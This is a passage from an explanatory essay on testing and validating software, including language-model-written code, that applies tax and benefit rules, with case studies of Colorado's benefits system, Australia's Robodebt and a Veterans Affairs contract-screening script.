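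For a contested rule, an agency can write down the expected answer under each reading before it chooses one. In the Korean example, a report for 2019 from a protected company above the ceiling would have two expected answers, "SME" and "not an SME". Running the program then shows which reading it follows. The choice of reading belongs to an official with authority to interpret the rule, subject to the courts. If the agency labels the tests that depend on that choice, a programmer can find and change them when a court decides otherwise.

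## Checks that need no expected answers

An agency without a reliable set of correct answers can still compare a program's outputs with each other or with another program's outputs. If two outputs can't both be right, the agency knows there is an error without having to work out the correct amount.

### Comparing two similar people

A metamorphic relation states how a program's output must change, or stay the same, when one part of the input changes. For example, under SNAP's income rules, an older applicant should never get a smaller benefit than an otherwise identical younger one. A tester can check this by running the program twice and changing only the applicant's age. A program that exempted people under 60 from the gross income test, instead of people 60 and over, would fail. The program with the age limit of 65 passes, because the relation holds for any age limit.

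A more specific relation catches the wrong age limit. When a tester runs the program for the woman with a $1,700 pension and high medical costs at 59 and again at 60, her benefit must go up, because only elderly or disabled members may deduct medical costs. The faulty program returns $28 both times. The tester doesn't have to calculate the correct benefit of $118, but does have to know from the rule that the change comes at 60.

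Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied the method to US tax programs. With legal and tax experts, they wrote 16 relations based on official tax publications. In one relation, the refund that the program calculates for a taxpayer aged 65 or older must be at least as large as the refund for an otherwise identical younger taxpayer, because older taxpayers get a larger standard deduction. Tax owed counts as a negative refund.

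Their tool alters a made-up return at random, then runs the program on that return with and without a change to the one fact in question. When a pair violates the relation, the tool searches for worse violations nearby. The researchers tested four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, the free program that Han and colleagues later used to repair model-written code.

The clearest fault concerned the earned income tax credit, which supports people on low and moderate incomes. For 2020, married people who filed separately could not claim it, so entering a credit on their return should have made no difference:

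F(with the credit) = F(without the credit).

OpenTaxSolver's 2020 version violated this in 16,381 of 19,936 tests because it did not check whether the taxpayer was eligible. It also gave the credit to couples with incomes above the limit in all 18,258 tests. The 2018 and 2019 versions satisfied every relation that applied to them. The 2020 version violated seven and the 2021 version six, though a few of these relations failed only in rare cases, some with refunds close to zero.

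For 2021, separate filers became eligible, so the researchers changed the relation to

F(with the credit) ≥ F(without the credit).

OpenTaxSolver now passed all 32,343 tests without correction, because the law had changed to allow what the program was already doing. But a program that still refused the credit to every separate filer would also pass, since equal refunds satisfy "greater than or equal to". The relation holds under both the old law and the new one, so it can't show which one the program follows. Requiring a strictly larger refund for an eligible separate filer would catch a program that still applied the old rule, provided that whoever wrote the relation knew the law had changed.

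### When a model writes the relations

In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) had models write both the tax software and the relations. Their system, Synedrion, has five agents. A tax expert agent turns official tax documents into structured data and writes a specification for each function. One coder writes the function, a senior coder compares it with the specification, and a second coder revises it if necessary. A testing agent then runs the code on related taxpayer cases and reports any violations of the relations to the senior coder for repair.

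Pairwise comparisons miss some serious errors. In the researchers' example, a single person with an income of $20,000 owes 10 percent on the first $11,600 and 12 percent on the rest, or $2,168. A program that charges 12 percent on everything gives $2,400, but a pairwise comparison misses the error because the program never charges a richer person less than a poorer one. Synedrion therefore also uses "higher-order" relations, which compare how fast the tax rises between several incomes.

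For a single person in 2021, the rate went from 12 to 22 percent at $40,525. If T is the tax, the testing agent can compare

R₁ = (T(40,525) − T(35,000)) / 5,525

with

R₂ = (T(48,000) − T(35,000)) / 13,000.

A correct program gives 12 percent for R₁ and 17.75 percent for R₂. The test requires R₂ to be higher, so a program that applies a flat tax fails. But a program that wrongly starts the 22 percent rate at $38,000 still passes, with rates of about 16.6 and 19.7 percent. Another relation in the paper is supposed to reject flat taxes but doesn't, because it requires two rates to differ by less than 0.12, and under a flat tax they differ by zero.

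The table shows results for the hardest of six tasks, which concerned payments from pensions and retirement accounts. Each model or team wrote ten programs. The first figure is the average share of tests passed, and the figure in brackets is the share passed by the worst program.

| Model | One model, step-by-step prompt | Agents without relations | Agents with pairwise relations | Agents with higher-order relations |
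|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% (0%) | 62% (45%) | 68% (55%) | 75% (69%) |
| GPT-4o | 14% (9%) | 83% (72%) | 86% (83%) | 93% (88%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% (15%) | 85% (78%) | 90% (86%) | 95% (93%) |

Most of the improvement came from dividing the work among agents, before any testing with relations. The relations mainly helped the worst programs, and higher-order relations roughly quadrupled the text the models processed. These models are now old, and GPT-6 has since written a nearly correct tax program in one pass, so a current model would probably gain less.

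The scores measure agreement with a reference program that the researchers wrote by hand for tax year 2021. They generated the test inputs by tracing the paths through that program, so a rule missing from the program would have no test of its own. They checked the program at boundary values and compared parts of it with other tools, including OpenTaxSolver, but they acknowledge that it "may contain logical bugs".

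Bae points out that the study does not examine whether a relation encodes one reading of the law. In most of the experiments, the same model interpreted the rules, wrote the code and proposed the test cases. If the regulation defines "elderly" as 60 or older and the model takes it to mean 65 or older, the model could write a relation requiring the benefit to rise between 64 and 65, and its faulty program would pass. It makes sense for a lawyer to approve the relations first, since "the benefit rises at 60" is as quick to check against the regulation as an expected answer.

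### Searching for cases with two answers or none

Some errors can be detected without any comparison, because the program gives contradictory answers or no answer. Catala, a programming language for legislation, exposes these errors. Programmers write a general rule and its exceptions separately, as legislators often do in statutes. If two exceptions apply at once and nobody has stated which takes priority, the program stops and reports a conflict.

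*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that searches for such cases. Its example is an invented income tax of 20 percent, reduced to 10 percent for people with incomes up to $10,000 and to 15 percent for households with three or more children. The tool first runs the program for someone with no income and no children, and records which conditions led to the result. It then reverses the last condition and has a solver find inputs that fit, in this case no income and three children. Both exceptions apply, so the program reports a conflict. Two more runs cover the remaining paths. A lawyer then has to decide which rate a poor family with three children should pay.

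For French rental housing benefits, the tool generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours and found one conflict. One provision covers people who share a flat and another covers people who rent a single room, but neither settles what happens when roommates share a bedroom. Denis Merigoux had already noticed the same problem while writing the program. The authorities considered the case unlikely and gave no interpretation.

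The tool also found all 20 errors that the researchers planted in the program, taking about half a second each on average. The researchers created the errors by removing or duplicating exceptions or reversing conditions. They kept only changes that left the program with no answer or with a conflict, problems that a wrong number usually doesn't cause.

Lawyers can check the amounts in the generated tests, and the tool chooses round sums of money where possible to make this easier. But 186,390 tests are too many to check by hand, and even a set that covers every path may not contain the case that matters. For example, ages 30 and 65 would cover both paths of the SNAP function, but the faulty program gives the legally correct answer at both ages.

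### Comparing separately written programs

These generated inputs are more useful when there is a second program to compare with the first. Suppose another model codes the SNAP rule correctly, and the tool covers that program's two paths with ages 30 and 60. If the agency runs both programs at 30, 60 and 65, they disagree about the 60-year-old. An expert looks up the definition and finds that the first program is wrong. The expert needs to consult the law only where the programs differ.

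Engineers have long used several versions of a program in safety-critical systems, an approach called N-version programming. The system usually takes the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and names cost as a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started to experiment with them. For legal rules, sending disagreements to an expert is safer than taking the majority answer, because most of the programs may contain the same misreading.

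A solver can find the disagreements, as it did for the EU provisions. Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the method with a fictitious rule on personal data. An organisation may keep data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure, but leaves open whether one of them is enough. Let b mean that there is a legal basis, p that the period has expired, and e that the person has requested erasure. Two versions of the rule are

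A: keep if b and not (p or e),

B: keep if b and not (p and e).

The solver searches for values of b, p and e for which A and B give different results, and finds that they differ whenever there is a legal basis and exactly one ground for deletion. For example, if a hospital's retention period for a patient's records expired last month and the patient has not asked for erasure, the hospital may no longer keep the records under A but may keep them under B.

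Real provisions can produce far too many disagreements for an expert to read. For some pairs of versions, the solver needed only one pattern of facts to describe the disagreements, but for one pair it needed 58,283. Vernie and Grabmair grouped patterns with the same cause, kept the shortest from each group, and capped the total at 25 per provision. This left 148 cases for ten provisions, few enough for an expert to read, although the cap could exclude an important case.

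Agreement can also be misleading when two versions share few concepts, because there is little to compare. Among pairs that shared very few concepts, 97 percent never disagreed, compared with about half of the pairs that had enough in common. An agency can largely avoid this by specifying the inputs, such as age, income and household size, before anyone writes a program.

Describing a disagreement as a case also means the expert doesn't have to read code. In a study reported in *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) gave 18 law students a short program based on US tax law, with "less than or equal to" deliberately changed to "greater than or equal to". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging for people with no programming experience,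 but an agency would need reviewers to catch such errors more reliably.

### Programs that fail together

Comparing programs cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict.

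Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the experiment examined only one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. A second version can still be worth having, but its value can't be estimated by multiplying failure rates.

For example, suppose that an agency codes 1,000 rules and that each of two models misreads 50 of them. If the misreadings were independent, the models would both misread about 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5 rules. But suppose instead that the wording of 20 rules misleads every model, and that each model's other 30 misreadings fall at random among the remaining 980 rules. The number they share is then

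20 + (30 × 30)/980 ≈ 21.

If models that misread the same rule also give the same wrong answers, the comparison can expose only about 29 of the first model's 50 misreadings, instead of 47 or 48. A third model would expose about one more. Lecture slides from the University of Washington likewise suggest that extra versions may bring an additive rather than a multiplicative benefit.

These numbers are invented, but an agency could estimate its own by having several models code rules whose meaning is settled. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that errors are independent in software that must almost never fail. Benefits programs have much higher error rates, so shared errors should be easier to measure.

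Language models sometimes share errors, as the two Claude models did when they reviewed the Django patches. In the study by Vernie and Grabmair, comparing two models' versions of the directive on unfair contracts showed that one model required two conditions where either should have been enough, but it did not reveal an example that both models had misread. Neither study measured how often models misread the same rule.

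Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, so an error in it could have affected every version. Each model should therefore work from the regulation rather than from a shared summary.

### Existing calculators

An agency may already have a second program, such as an older calculator or an official simulator. People probably wrote it without seeing the new code, which makes some shared mistakes less likely. But it may be out of date or wrong, so an expert still has to settle each disagreement between the programs. The makers of PolicyEngine, a free model of US taxes and benefits, check their tax rules against TAXSIM. Bae found that TAXSIM had mixed figures from two years.

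Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko wrote a Catala program for French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. They ran test cases through their program and the official simulator and found no discrepancies. The simulator didn't cover children in the custody of social services, so they looked at its source code, which belongs to the OpenFisca project. They noticed that the code omitted article L755-12, which exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap on family benefits. OpenFisca corrected the omission after they reported it.

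The simulator had passed the comparison despite this fault, presumably because no test case had a one-child family overseas with an income above the cap. A tool like CUTECat could in principle generate such a family from the Catala program, where the exception has a separate execution path.

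## The record of systems in use

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko could trace the missing overseas exemption because OpenFisca's code is public. Most systems that decide benefits run on closed code, so outsiders learn about their faults mostly from lawsuits, audits and journalists. Three well-documented failures had different causes. In Colorado, the code departed from the rules it was supposed to apply. In Australia, the code did what officials wanted, which was unlawful. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a program used a language model to judge each case, and the model made many mistakes. No language model wrote the Colorado or Australian code, so those two cases show how rule-applying software fails and how people find out, but not how often models get rules wrong.

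### Wrong rules in Colorado

In September 2004, Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, which works out who qualifies for Medicaid, food stamps and cash welfare. The contractor EDS built the software that processes each case, and programmers employed by the state entered the rules in "decision tables". By April 2007 they had entered more than 900 incorrect rules, according to Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*. Citron, a law professor, had obtained the state's notes on its corrections through a public records request. Some of the errors were:

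| Programme | What the system did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Applied income and asset limits to patients with breast or cervical cancer | Denied eligible patients |
| Medicaid | Rejected pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | Denied eligible women |
| Food stamps | Did not count phone bills as an expense | Benefits too low |
| Food stamps | Did not count Medicare premiums as an expense for disabled people | Benefits too low |
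| Food stamps | Accepted college students who worked less than the required 20 hours a week | Paid ineligible people |
| Food stamps | Ignored a child's earnings when the child was head of the household | Benefits too high |

The figure of 900 includes both misreadings and coding slips, which the notes don't separate. In a 2005 review, the consulting firm Deloitte attributed some of the errors to programmers who had misinterpreted the policy. Citron thinks the programmers in the cancer case may have understood the rule but coded it badly.

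The system also asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron argues that this question went beyond any permissible interpretation of the rules and in effect created a new rule. She could not establish whether programmers or officials had thought of it, because the state gave her no notes on how the tables were written. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the question, since a tester who takes the list of questions as given checks only what the program does with the answers. Requiring a legal citation beside each question would have been a better check, because whoever added this one would have had to look for a provision to support it.

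A modest set of test cases would have been enough to catch most of the other errors. A Medicaid expert could have described a breast cancer patient whose income was above the limits in the code, written "eligible" as the expected answer, and run the case before launch. But EDS did not test the system for mistakes in the rules, and the state piloted it for only 20 days in a few counties before using it everywhere. In a 2007 audit of a similar system in Texas, auditors ran only six test cases for food stamps, and the system got four of them wrong.

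People noticed Colorado's errors because there were so many. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. State auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of the food stamp applications they sampled and in 41 percent of the Medicaid cases, though some of these errors may not have come from a wrong rule. Newspapers reported individual cases, and a legal advocacy group filed a class action. The state later repaid $9.4 million to the Department of Agriculture over errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

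Caseworkers knew about many of the faults and entered fictitious data to make the system produce the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. Corrections could still take years. The *Denver Post* reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and the programmers fixed it in March 2007. Citron suspects that the system's invalid rules might have stayed hidden if it had failed less badly.

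These caseworkers were supposed to be a safeguard because they reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions, as caseworkers did in Texas. Citron attributes the weakness of this safeguard to "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for information that contradicts it. The pages of workarounds suggest that the safeguard was also weak because caseworkers often noticed errors but could not correct the rule that caused them.

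### An unlawful rule in Australia

Robodebt was a scheme the Australian government launched in 2015 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax office records. It spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the result as what the person had earned in each period.

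An invented benefit shows what this does. Suppose the benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that the person earns in that fortnight. A student earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops working and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income and receives $500 each time. Let B(y) be the benefit for someone who earns y in a fortnight, and Y her income for the year. Averaging gives her a debt of

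13 × (B(0) − B(Y/26)) = 13 × (500 − 50) = $5,850,

although she owes nothing. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, pointed out in The Conversation. He had analysed the scheme's data for the royal commission that investigated it, and concluded that averaging was completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

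A programmer could have implemented this formula without bugs, and a language model could do so today. Unit tests and a formal proof based on the specification would both have succeeded, because the specification itself required averaging.

Validation could have caught the fault. A lawyer with authority to stop the project needed to compare the proposed calculation with the social security legislation before anyone wrote code. Officials could also have tried the calculation on people whose payslips for each fortnight were available, and seen it produce debts for people who had been paid correctly. A metamorphic relation would have exposed the fault too. Under the invented benefit, what the student earned before she claimed can't affect what she was owed afterwards, so doubling those earnings should leave her debt at zero. With averaging, her debt rises from $5,850 to $6,500.

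The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Whiteford told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". Tribunals rejected the method in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government nevertheless kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

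By then the scheme had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The prime minister quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Better testing might have produced the evidence sooner, but officials continued the scheme for three years despite public criticism and adverse tribunal decisions, and they might well have ignored a failed test too.

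### A model judging contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In March 2025, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia started work at the VA for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. He had no experience in health care or government. By his second day he had written, with help from AI, the first version of a script for finding contracts that the VA could cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and its list of more than 2,000 flagged contracts from a source. It asked half a dozen experts in AI and procurement to examine them, and all of the experts considered the script flawed.

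Lavingia's script used an OpenAI model to judge every contract. It first sent the model the beginning of the document to extract details such as the contract's total value. It then sent the same text again for the model to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for something the VA could do without.

Several faults were in the code and the instructions, so a more capable model would not have fixed them. The script passed on only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, which in these contracts contain little more than a summary. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. The instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but they left key terms such as "core medical/benefits" undefined and did not explain what a hospital needs to treat patients. ProPublica's separate analysis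 of the instructions describes how the model flagged contracts for internet service because they were several layers removed from clinical care, which was a reasonable application of the flawed instructions.

The model itself made other errors. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Another contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model found none of the details it had to extract, treated the contract as one for administrative support, and classed it as munchable.

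Ordinary code could have limited the effects of both errors. The correct values were available in public databases, so the script did not need a model to extract them. A single line could have sent any contract that lacked details to a person for review. Even without the databases, the same value appearing 1,100 times should have raised suspicion, since those contracts alone would have added up to about $37 billion.

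A small trial in which VA contracting staff classified a few dozen contracts before seeing the model's answers would have exposed the vague standard. The staff would probably have objected to cancelling the internet service. ProPublica found that the script's clarifications based on past errors all dealt with cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts, so nobody seems to have corrected it for flagging too many.

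The VA says its employees make the decisions. Its press secretary said that contracting experts and senior staff review a contract several times before the department cancels or reduces it. Lavingia likewise said that the VA ended no contract without human review, and that staff later corrected the wrong values. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. This doesn't prove that the script caused the cancellations, because reviewers may have had their own reasons.

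It is hard to judge how thorough the reviews were. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. One remembered having only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited such defences to 255 characters, but both predate Lavingia's script. The case also provides little evidence about code written by models, since ProPublica does not identify which lines AI wrote or trace any fault to them.

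### Model-written rules in 2026

US states are rewriting a great deal of eligibility code at once. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 changed the rules for Medicaid and SNAP, and states must put its Medicaid work requirements into effect by 1 January 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS secures $600M in tech support for Medicaid work rules*. Liss and Pradhan (2026) report in *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* that states are paying contractors millions of dollars to update systems that have a history of cutting off eligible people. The deadline probably makes it tempting to use language models, which can draft rule code in minutes.

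There is little public evidence that anyone has used a language model to write code that decides cases. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, lists what vendors are offering the states in *Pledges from Medicaid Technology Companies to Support Community Engagement Implementation* (2026). The closest match is a tool from the contractor GDIT that uses AI to reduce the time agencies spend on enforcing and updating Medicaid policy. It is unclear from the description whether the tool writes eligibility rules, summarises policy documents or does something else. Another vendor, Conduent, offers AI that assesses individual cases, picking out applications likely to be fraudulent.

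Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog of claims in one month. It is unclear from the agency's statement whether the system wrote code that people could inspect or decided the cases itself. Either way, its speed is not evidence that it learned the rules correctly. Checking that would require comparing a sample of its decisions with answers worked out from the regulations.

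It is also unclear what official requirements there are to check such code. CMS refers to federal requirements for the vendors' products, but says that listing a company does not mean CMS has found that its products meet them. The list itself does not require companies to test the rules or disclose which parts a model wrote. In October 2026, a year after opening an inquiry into Deloitte and other contractors, Democratic senators urged the federal government to impose stricter rules on companies that build eligibility systems (Liss and Pradhan, 2026, *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*).

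In 2008, Citron proposed that federal procurement regulations could require a system to pass test cases designed by independent policy experts before a state accepts it from a vendor. The agency would run the tests again whenever the policy changed. She also suggested that the details might be kept confidential so that vendors could not tailor a system to the tests. The proposal would work equally well for code written by a language model.

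### How errors come to light after launch

After launch, finding an error often depends on whether the person it harms persists. Michigan's Deloitte-run system wrongly denied Medicaid to Marie Noon in 2025, and the state took months to reverse the decision (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026, *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*). Noon wanted to give up several times, even though she is a former bank manager who is comfortable with technology. People whom a system overpays have less reason to report the error. Colorado's ineligible students, for example, were unlikely to complain about receiving food stamps.

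The letters that agencies send can make errors harder to spot. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) cites state audits that found problems with 67 percent of Medicaid letters from late 2019 and 90 percent of those from early 2023. More than 85 percent of the people who lost benefits for failing to provide information had never learned what information the state needed. The Center is not neutral, since it campaigns for reform and brought the earlier class action, but the figures are the auditors'. The report also describes a fault that was denying coverage to a woman with a high-risk pregnancy. A county worker discovered the fault, and Deloitte, which has maintained the system since 2018, took at least two months to correct it.

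Finding a wrong rule usually requires hiring an expert to examine the program, and Citron expects US courts to consider this too expensive for a single case. When courts decide what procedures a person is entitled to, they weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost. If an expert charges $20,000 to find the wrong age limit in the SNAP example, the expense looks out of proportion to the $876 a year that the 62-year-old woman with the $1,800 pension loses. But if 1,000 other people lose as much as she does, correcting the rule is worth about $877,000 a year. Citron argues that courts should count those future cases, because once a programmer has corrected the code, applying it to everyone else costs almost nothing.

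Outsiders can rarely check these systems for such errors. In 2024, 25 states had eligibility-system contracts with Deloitte, and officials and the company turned policy into code "behind closed doors", as Medical Xpress (2024) put it. Texas refused a request for its system's data model, saying it was not public information. Even the contracts can be hard to get, and advocates had to collect them through records requests and online research for the National Health Law Program's *New NHeLP Map Reveals the Private Companies*. Private lenders have even less reason to publish the code that decides who gets a loan.

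For these reasons, a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that model-written rules are safe. Before the public can hear of a misreading by a model, somebody has to notice a wrong decision, trace it to a rule in the code, and establish that a model wrote that rule. Suppose that each of these steps succeeds one time in five, given that the earlier ones have. Then only 1 in 125 faulty programs would become a documented case. If 100 such programs were in use, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

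(1 − 1/125)^100 ≈ 45%.

The numbers are invented, and a failure as large as Colorado's would be much easier to notice. But a single wrong definition that affects a few thousand people could easily go unreported for years.

Agencies could make the last two steps much easier by keeping better records. Citron could count Colorado's wrong rules only because the state had written a note for each correction. If agencies also recorded who or what wrote each rule, and published the corrections, researchers could directly compare the error rates of models and programmers.
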